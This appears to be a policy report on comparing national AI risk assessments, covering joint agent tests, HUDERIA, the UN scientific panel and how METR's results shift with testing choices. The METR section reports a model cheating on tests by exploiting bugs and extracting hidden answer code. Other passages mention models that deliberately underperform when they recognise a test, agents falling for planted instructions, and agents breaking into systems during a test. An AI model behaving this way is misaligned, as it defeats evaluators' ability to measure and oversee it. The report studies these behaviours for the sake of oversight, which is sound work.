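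A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. A smaller, openly available model averaged 23%. With 156 tasks, chance alone puts a margin of about 8 percentage points on either side of a 46% pass rate, and many of the smaller differences between languages could therefore be due to chance. Each agent also attempted the tasks only once in each language.

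A higher pass rate did not always mean a more careful agent. On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that marked the Farsi answers suspected that the model was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, since its tools also failed much more often in that language. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

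The AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one task the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter, perhaps because the two teams handled unclear cases differently.

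In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other models on 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They found signs of faults in the test's virtual machines in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so some of those failures may have been caused by the test rather than by the model's lack of skill.

### The same test in Singapore and South Korea

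Of the existing tests, one run by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, from June 2026, comes closest to showing whether two assessors would agree. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. In one scenario, an assistant has to arrange a meeting with another firm and email everyone a summary of the previous one. The notes also record that the assistant's company is considering suing the other firm, information that only colleagues may see.

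Each institute wrote six of the 12 scenarios. Both institutes used the same three agents, the same marking criteria and the same AI judge, but each built its own software environment and ran each agent ten times on each scenario. This table shows the share of runs in which the agent did the whole task correctly and met every safety criterion. The report does not name the agents.

| Scenarios written by | Agent | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
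|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 percentage points of each other. The exception is agent B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap comes almost entirely from correctness. B met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's, but it did the task correctly in 35 runs in Singapore and only 21 in South Korea. On correctness alone, it was the best of the three agents in Singapore's tests of these scenarios and the worst in South Korea's. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in a hundred, and the chance of seeing at least one such gap in the whole table would be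 about one in twenty. The two environments therefore probably differed in some way that affected B's performance.

Some of the smaller differences come from a counting rule. Singapore left out 17 runs of the South Korean scenarios that reached the length limit before the agent had finished, whereas South Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted them as failures, its figure for agent A would have fallen from 21.4% to 20.0%, the same as South Korea's.

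This is fairly good agreement, though the institutes had settled the scenarios, the criteria and the judge in advance. Their staff checked only a tenth of the judge's verdicts by hand, and a shared judge makes the same mistakes in both countries. The results might have differed more if each government had chosen its own judge.

The network has since completed its first best-practice guidance, published in 2026 for independent organisations that evaluate models. According to UK AISI, it covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, bring out a model's best performance and keep records. The members plan to agree further guidance, particularly on agents. The 2026 guidance is the closest AI equivalent to the IPCC's good practice guidance of 2000, but it covers how to test models, not how to estimate harm in a country.

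### HUDERIA and effects on rights

A model that passes every test can still do harm if a public office uses it badly. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which most European countries belong, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing the risks and impact of individual uses of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's AI committee adopted it as non-binding guidance on 28 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology*. In April 2026 the Council published it with practical materials for assessors, which it describes as adaptable (Council of Europe, 2026).

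The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists the stages. Suppose that a city council wants to use an AI system to pick out housing benefit claims for fraud checks:

1. In the scoping stage, officials describe what the system does, what data it uses and whom it affects.
2. They look for risk factors, such as old records with errors or claimants who don't speak the local language well.
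3. They consult the people concerned, including claimants and caseworkers.
4. They assess in detail which rights the system could harm, how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.
5. They plan how to reduce the risk, for example by having a caseworker review every flagged claim before the council stops a payment.

They then repeat the assessment when the system or its setting changes.

HUDERIA makes officials ask sensible questions, but two assessors could easily answer them differently. Suppose a council's system wrongly delays 200 of 10,000 claims a year. One assessor might call the harm serious because families could miss their rent, and another might call it moderate because the council pays the money later. Council of Europe staff had set out to provide "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying risky systems, according to the *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact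 Assessment Methodology* (2022). The version the committee adopted leaves much more to the user. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* reports trials in Norway and Spain. If two countries assessed the same system, the results would show how much the assessors' judgements differ.

HUDERIA accompanies the Council's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. LexBlog lists the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan among the signatories. Parties must meet the minimum standards for managing risks and impacts in Chapter V of the treaty, but ICTlogy explains that they can use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method. Like the FATF's Recommendation 1, the treaty requires assessment but not a particular method, so its parties' assessments may be just as hard to compare.

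### National reports on readiness

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, already produces national AI reports on a common template. It launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in December 2022 to help governments apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The template has five dimensions (legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological), which UNESCO divides into quantitative and qualitative indicators. Officials answer a questionnaire, workshops gather the views of companies and civil society, and the country publishes a report with recommendations. About 50 countries are working with the method, and Chile was the first to finish, according to Índice Latam.

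The reports contain useful facts about government. Cambodia's report found that the country had no finalised national AI strategy and that its institutions were somewhat fragmented, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). El Salvador's found strong data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. India's, published in February 2026, drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations across government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

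UNESCO expects the reports to allow comparisons between countries, and for some indicators they should. Two assessors would usually agree on whether a country has a data protection law, but less often on whether its institutions are fragmented. Much of the evidence also comes from officials describing their own government.

The template also measures readiness rather than risk. It does not estimate how many people an AI system could harm, how badly, or how likely that is. Suppose hospitals in one country use a faulty diagnostic system on a million patients a year, while a neighbouring country has no AI laws and hardly any AI. The first country could do well on all five dimensions and the second badly, yet the first has far more patients at risk. Better infrastructure can even raise the risk, because it lets more people use AI.

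The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has a separate national template, the AI Landscape Assessment. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these assessments, with 10 more under way, and focuses mostly on how countries adopt AI. A government can now have assessments on file with two UN bodies, under different templates, without having an estimate of its AI risk.

### What the EU asks of developers

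The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for something much closer to a risk estimate. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced ones to evaluate them, assess and reduce *systemic risks* (those that could affect society on a large scale), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Companies can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act.

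The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks (ALLAI, 2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company develops *risk scenarios* for how each could come about, then analyses them using tests of the model and other evidence. The chapter also commits signatories to estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Before selling the model in the EU, the company has to send a report on this work to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm BCLP.

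None of the other methods here combines tests of a model with an estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But two companies with equally dangerous models could report quite different risks, since each develops its own scenarios and designs most of its own tests. The chapter also often requires signatories to use at least the state of the art (European Commission, 2025). That is sensible in a fast-moving field, but an estimate from 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2025 unless someone repeats the older test with the newer method.

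The code provides a partial check by requiring independent evaluators to test the model as well. A company can avoid this requirement if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the wiki article, this second exemption depends partly on comparable scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The comparison is fair only if the same people tested both models in the same way. When Singapore and South Korea tested one agent on the same scenarios, they got 58.3% and 35.0%, so a company that compared its own score with another laboratory's could wrongly conclude that the two models are similar or that they differ.

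The chapter covers models but not the AI systems that other firms build on them. A developer therefore assesses its model once for the whole EU, and the German and Greek governments could not learn from its report how much of the risk falls on their own countries.

### What companies report about themselves

The OECD runs a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer structured questions about how they carry out these actions, including how they identify risks and share information. The OECD publishes the answers. Its *A milestone in international AI transparency* presents the first 19 reports, and its later *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 in the initial round.

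Companies assess their own practices under the scheme. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD neither endorses nor certifies the participants. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round and found that writing the reports was useful to companies both internally and externally. They also noted the framework's broad flexibility. One company might answer a question about risk assessment by describing tests that outsiders ran, and another by describing a committee. Readers can find both answers in the same place in each report but cannot use them to rank the companies' risks. The OECD has since streamlined the questions, and its next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026.

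Companies can also follow joint standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its use of AI, and auditors can certify that it meets them. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. Two auditors should usually agree on whether a company has the procedures that 42001 requires. But the certificate doesn't measure how risky the company's AI systems are, so a bank with a risky credit model and a bakery with a harmless chatbot could both earn it.

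### The missing national estimate

A national inventory multiplies activity data by emission factors to estimate emissions. Governments can't yet estimate the expected harm from AI in the same way, by multiplying the amount of use in national statistics by the failure rates in the institutes' tests. The tests put agents in difficult situations on purpose, so they don't measure how often AI fails in ordinary use.

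In one of Singapore's scenarios, an online customer asks about a late delivery and has instructions to be pushy and demand the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must keep confidential. Agents A and C handled the delivery question correctly in every run, but also broke at least one safety criterion every time. The IPCC's default for a dairy cow describes a typical animal, but this test describes an unusually difficult customer, so its failure rate cannot simply be multiplied by a country's total delivery queries. If a country's shops handled 5 million of these queries a year with such an agent, the test rate would imply 5 million leaks. If only 1% of real customers asked for supplier details and the agent always gave in, there would be 50,000. Neither this test nor any of the other methods measures how many real customers ask.

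For rare and very large harms, the EU code's estimates of likelihood and severity are more useful, but they cover a model rather than a country. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that criminals will use its model to shut down a power grid somewhere in the world. A country with old control systems and few security staff might account for a large part of that risk, and one with well-defended grids for almost none. To divide the risk between countries, someone would have to assess each country's defences by the same method. UNESCO's questionnaire can record that a country has a cybersecurity law, but not how well its grid would withstand an attack. Global surveys of AI risk, such as the International AI Safety Report, don't divide it by country either.

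Two governments could therefore use every method described here, get similar scores for the same models, and still have no estimates of their own national risk to compare.

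## Which body could write and adopt a reference method for AI, 2025–2026

The IPCC's three working groups assess what scientists know about the climate, and a separate inventory task force writes the methods countries use to estimate their emissions. The working groups can describe both sides when experts disagree, but the task force has to specify what the person compiling the numbers should do.

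Suppose an AI agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a simulated network attack. Some experts would report 20%. Others would report the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, because a real attacker can keep trying. That chance is 89% if the attempts are independent. Experts writing an assessment could explain both figures, but a body writing a reference method would have to choose one, or require both, so that two governments with the same test records reported the same result.

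Two international groups now assess the science of AI, and neither of them writes methods.

### The International AI Safety Report

The older group began its work after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The governments there asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a report on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each the work of about a hundred researchers. About thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD name advisers who comment on the drafts, but the researchers decide what goes in, and they recommend no policies. Between the two editions they published two short updates, because a yearly report could not keep up with new models.

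This arrangement is quick and attracts good researchers, but it depends on the goodwill of a few governments. No treaty or UN resolution requires anyone to continue it, and Britain, which provides the staff, could stop paying. The United States took part in the 2025 edition but did not back the one in 2026.

### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed a list with no more than two people of any nationality, and the Assembly voted on it.

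The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China, Russia and EU governments voted in favour. The 40 members still include two Americans, as well as two Chinese, and all serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore leads both assessments.

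Bengio explained the Panel's working methods to the Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Seven working groups each took a theme, such as the economy or human rights, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole Panel met weekly, and a smaller group settled urgent editorial questions. The members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July. The first full report is due in 2027, and until then the Panel is publishing briefs on single topics. The first brief, in September, dealt with AI agents that had broken into a company's systems during a test (see the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

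Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have to agree with each other but not with governments. In its preliminary report, the Panel (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The UN does not review or approve the findings, whereas governments accept each IPCC methodology report as a whole. Because it doesn't need government approval, the Panel can publish quickly and avoid the kind of dispute over dates that has held up the IPCC since 2024. But no government has committed itself to anything in the report.

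Ressa told the Assembly that consensus among scientists also has a drawback. Forty people who must agree move towards moderate positions, so the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". An assessment written this way is still useful, because readers learn the minimum that everyone accepts. Consensus on a method is harder, since experts can all agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about how many attempts to give it in a test. The IPCC guidelines handle such differences by offering three tiers and letting countries justify a method of their own. A method for AI would probably need something similar.

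### What the mandate allows

The Panel's assessments must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. On 1 July, according to a United Nations transcript, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it prescribed nothing.

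A method need not count as a prescription. The IPCC has much the same rule against prescription and still writes inventory methods, because the parties to the Paris Agreement decided that countries must use them. The Panel's task, to synthesise and analyse existing research, is a bigger obstacle. Writing a method would also mean testing it, choosing default values and revising them, and the IPCC's task force has a permanent support unit for such work. The Panel has a UN secretariat, but Bengio was already asking governments for money to hold more meetings in person. The members say in the preliminary report that they are ready to take on new tasks from governments. The Assembly could therefore ask them to set up a task force on methods, though the United States would probably vote against it.

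The Assembly also confined the Panel to non-military AI. The preliminary report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. Emissions inventories, by contrast, include military fuel. An AI risk assessment within the Panel's limits could cover a criminal gang using a model to attack a power grid but perhaps not a foreign army doing the same, though the grid's operators would need much the same defences against both.

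### What the Panel found about measurement

The Panel's members conclude that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Part of the problem is that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, set their own thresholds for danger, and largely choose which results government experts see.

Tests also become less useful over time. A model may have memorised the answers during training. The best models now get about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, up from 36% in 2023, so its scores hardly distinguish a very good model from a better one. Some models can recognise a test and may deliberately do badly on it. Inventory compilers do not have this last problem, because the carbon content of coal does not change when a laboratory tests it.

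Test authors therefore have to keep their questions secret and continually replace them. But the inventory rules rely on openness. The body that writes an AI method could publish the procedure, the scoring rules and the results, and leave the questions with an institution that other governments trust. That body will need to be such an institution or find one.

The Panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, surroundings and users. These differ between countries, as do languages. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. One machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". If Ethiopia used English test results as a default value, it would probably underestimate its risk.

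Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to do their own tests of the most advanced models, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws and codes of ethics, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

Some of the science is missing too. According to the Panel, AI is making it easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons, but the size of this risk is poorly understood. Experts could agree on how to test a model for knowledge that helps people make such weapons and still not know what a given score means for a country's yearly risk.

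### From Geneva to Bridgetown

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all countries, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, then in his last year as UN Secretary-General, opened it by calling for common baselines for the most advanced systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Guterres, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). He argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody.

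Delegates discussed the idea the next day, in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Costa Rica proposed that governments work on shared terms, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages before the 2027 dialogue in New York. Governments could later recognise each other's tests. Latvia also asked for shared evaluation methods. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk" AI, but warned that a single standard could be reduced to the lowest common denominator.

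Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said translating between existing rules is hard. When his company tried to match them up with an AI model, it found that they differed even on what "transparency" means. As he read the ISO standard, a model is transparent if people can explain its decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, transparency requires the company to keep logs and other evidence. A firm could therefore meet one definition without meeting the other.

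On 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The elements he proposed, listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

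The proposal is looser than the Paris rules. Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology without assuming that one model fits every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The summit aimed to identify principles and methods that governments could adapt to their own systems, and a treaty was not on the agenda, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The FATF tried much the same approach to money laundering, and the resulting country assessments could not be compared.

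Mediafax also reports figures from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, on who could apply such a method. Rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents, and low-income countries have six. A method that requires every government to run its own tests would therefore exclude many of them, unless they could use default values or share a laboratory. The UN is building a network for this purpose, and it had 27 centres in five regions by November.

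### Four possible authors

The candidates to write the method are a new task force under the Panel, the network of government AI institutes, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, and an expert body under a treaty such as the Council of Europe's AI convention.

| | Expertise | Access to models | Inclusiveness | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force under the UN Panel | Strong on AI research; would have to recruit testers | None of its own | All UN regions | Needs a new mandate; the Panel itself reported within five months | High with most governments, but the United States opposed the Panel |
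| Institutes' network | Strongest on testing | Some members test models before release, by agreement with companies | Small; mostly rich countries, without China | First guidance within two years of its first joint test | Official agencies, but no mandate from non-members |
| ISO/IEC committee | Strong on management and procedures | Through company experts who take part | Open to national standards bodies; poor countries are less active | Typically about three years per standard | Long established; WTO rules give its standards weight |
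| Treaty's expert body | Depends on whom governments nominate | None of its own | Parties to the treaty only | Slow; it does not exist yet | Could be binding, but only on the parties |

The network is the only candidate that has already had several governments run the same test and compare the results. The Singaporean and South Korean results mostly agreed, which is better evidence of a workable method than any other candidate has. But a government that had no part in writing the guidance has little reason to accept it as binding.

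ISO and IEC have a legal advantage. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must normally base their product rules on relevant international standards. An ISO/IEC test standard could therefore work somewhat like a Codex standard for food. But the WTO rule covers only product requirements, so it would not oblige a government to assess national risk. Companies, which have an interest in tests that their models pass, also supply many of the committee's experts.

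A treaty body would have the firmest legal basis but the fewest tools. Governments might also decline to endorse its work, as the parties to the biosafety treaty did in 2016.

The candidates could also share the work, as the IPCC did with the OECD and the International Energy Agency on the first inventory guidelines. The institutes could draft and try out the tests, and a task force under the Panel could then review the drafts with experts from countries outside the network. The review would be the weak point, because most of those experts could not rerun the tests.

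### The argument over an "IPCC for AI"

The phrase "IPCC for AI" has been popular since October 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They argued that politicians needed an independent account of what AI can do before trying to regulate it. The same year, Lewis Ho, Robert Trager, Bengio and others compared several kinds of international institution. They assigned scientific assessment to an expert commission and standard-setting to a separate organisation. They warned that the commission would have little research to summarise and that governments might politicise it.

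In 2024 Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues recommended dividing the assessment in two, with the UN running a broad one that involved all its members and independent scientists writing a narrower one on advanced AI. Roughly this arrangement now exists, but the standard-setting organisation that Ho and colleagues described does not.

One objection to copying the IPCC is that it is slow. It took 18 years for the 2006 inventory guidelines to be used in the first common reports, far longer than any AI model stays current. The figures in the Panel's report went up to May, and Ressa said on 1 July that May already felt like a while ago. Gill argued in Geneva that the multilateral model of the 1950s suits other fields better than AI. He prefers practical links between national systems, such as joint trials of new applications supervised by several regulators.

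However, some parts of a method can change slowly and others quickly. The IPCC's equations have lasted for decades, while new values are added to its database of emission factors between reports. Governments could agree once on how to choose a test, how many attempts to allow and what to record, and let a technical body replace the test questions every few months.

Politics is the other common worry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity have balanced the two and prompted governments to act together, but bodies that lose the balance lose their authority. Governments agreed on the outline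 of the IPCC's carbon removal report despite the deadlock over its next assessment. Methods may be easier to agree on than assessments, which is a reason to keep a task force on methods separate from the Panel's yearly report.

The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders lack access. Any university with a sealed chamber can measure a cow's methane and check the IPCC's figure, but only a developer, or someone it lets in, can test an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. An "IPCC for AI" could specify which results developers should hand over, but only the governments with power over those companies, mainly those of the United States and China, could make them do it.

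Some scientists want a body with more power than the IPCC has. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set rules for containing AI models skilled at hacking and to keep a register of serious incidents. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) names Bengio among the signatories. He is free to sign because he serves on the Panel in a personal capacity. But a government that opposes such a body may now find it easier to dismiss the Panel as partisan, the danger he described in July.

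### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The United States voted against the Panel and left the IPCC in January 2026, but it belongs to the institutes' network. At home it has relied on a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 and that has no formal means of enforcement. An administration with that approach might accept a common way of testing models from the network, where its own institute helps to write it, but is much less likely to accept one from the UN.

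China's position is almost the reverse. It voted for the Panel, and the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, said in the Assembly debate in June that the bloc had supported the Panel's creation. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) lists China among the countries that have nominated centres for the UN's new network. China is not a member of the institutes' network, so it would have had no say in a method written there.

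The EU already has its own AI law and belongs to the institutes' network. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, which suggests little urgency about a new international body. But in Geneva Leonardo Cervera Navas, a senior EU data protection official, wanted basic safety rules that apply everywhere, as they do in aviation. In Bridgetown the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government have signed the call.

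The ISO/IEC committee is the only candidate where American, Chinese and European delegations already write AI standards together. They could probably agree there on how to run and record a test. An agreement requiring every government to use the results to assess its own country's risk would have to come from elsewhere. The Bridgetown framework is the only current proposal that might lead to one. Guterres, its main advocate, leaves office at the end of December.

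## How much AI test results change with the method of testing, 2025–2026

Any body that writes a reference method for AI will have to settle testing details that can change a result more than the choice of model does. The best-documented examples come from METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It publishes much of its data, so outsiders can see how much each decision about method affects the result.

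### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, where "length" means how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task several times inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

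chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time:

80% horizon = h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ β)

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. Those values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Two governments could therefore use the same test records and publish horizons that differ by a factor of ten, because one chose a 50% success rate and the other 80%.

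A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds, on average, about half the time at tasks that take people 12 hours. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, and their chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time, but on these tasks ten attempts could not raise GPT-5's success rate much above two-thirds. An assessor who wants to know what a persistent attacker could do needs the results for each task as well as the average.

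### A correction and a recalculation

In March 2026 METR (2026) explained a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

METR also recalculated its results for older models, as inventory compilers do for past years, so the correction doesn't look like a drop in ability from one model to the next.

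Other choices that METR tested were matters of judgement, and some moved the result further than the mistake had. These are the 50% horizons they give for Claude Opus 4.6:

| How METR calculated it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
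| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and allowing for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, Opus 4.6's horizon gets shorter even though its record improves. The model sometimes failed very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the curve. Counting the easy tasks as solved makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% sooner. The drop from leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

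All five figures lie within METR's 95% range for the model, which is 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The range is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

### Three ways to score a cheat

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

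| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 40%, discarding them gives 67% and counting them as successes gives 80%. The difference is greater on long tasks, because discarding the cheats left METR with no data for several of the most informative tasks.

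The rule also changes how models rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

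Scoring cheats as failures makes sense if the question is whether a model can do a programmer's job. It is less obviously right for a government worried about hacking, since getting into files the tester meant to hide is close to the skill it fears. An agreed rule would also have to cover the instructions given to the model, because METR thinks their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

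### The harness

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. The model scored 62.7% the same day with a different harness. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the higher score relied on a "Provider Adapter" that rival developers can't use, and the lower one came from the benchmark's neutral Standard harness.

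The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives them all the same tools. But it can understate what a model does with software designed for that model, which matters for assessing risk if customers can get the software. The harness can also create differences between countries, as it may have done when Singapore and South Korea ran tests in separate environments. A reference method could require scores from both the Standard harness and the software designed for each model, though this would take more computing time.

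### Effort and safeguards

*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing time. For example, the blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index combining many benchmarks when testers use its maximum reasoning setting, but ties with its rivals at 62 points when they use the next setting down.

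Test results also depend on how long each run is allowed to last. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI models can carry out a cyberattack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. If the institute had stopped every run after ten hours, it would have recorded at most six successes.

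AISI ran the test without human defenders on the network and without the safeguards that stop the public version from helping with attacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could do, while testing without them shows what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the model. A country needs both results because the difference indicates how much it depends on a foreign company's safeguards.

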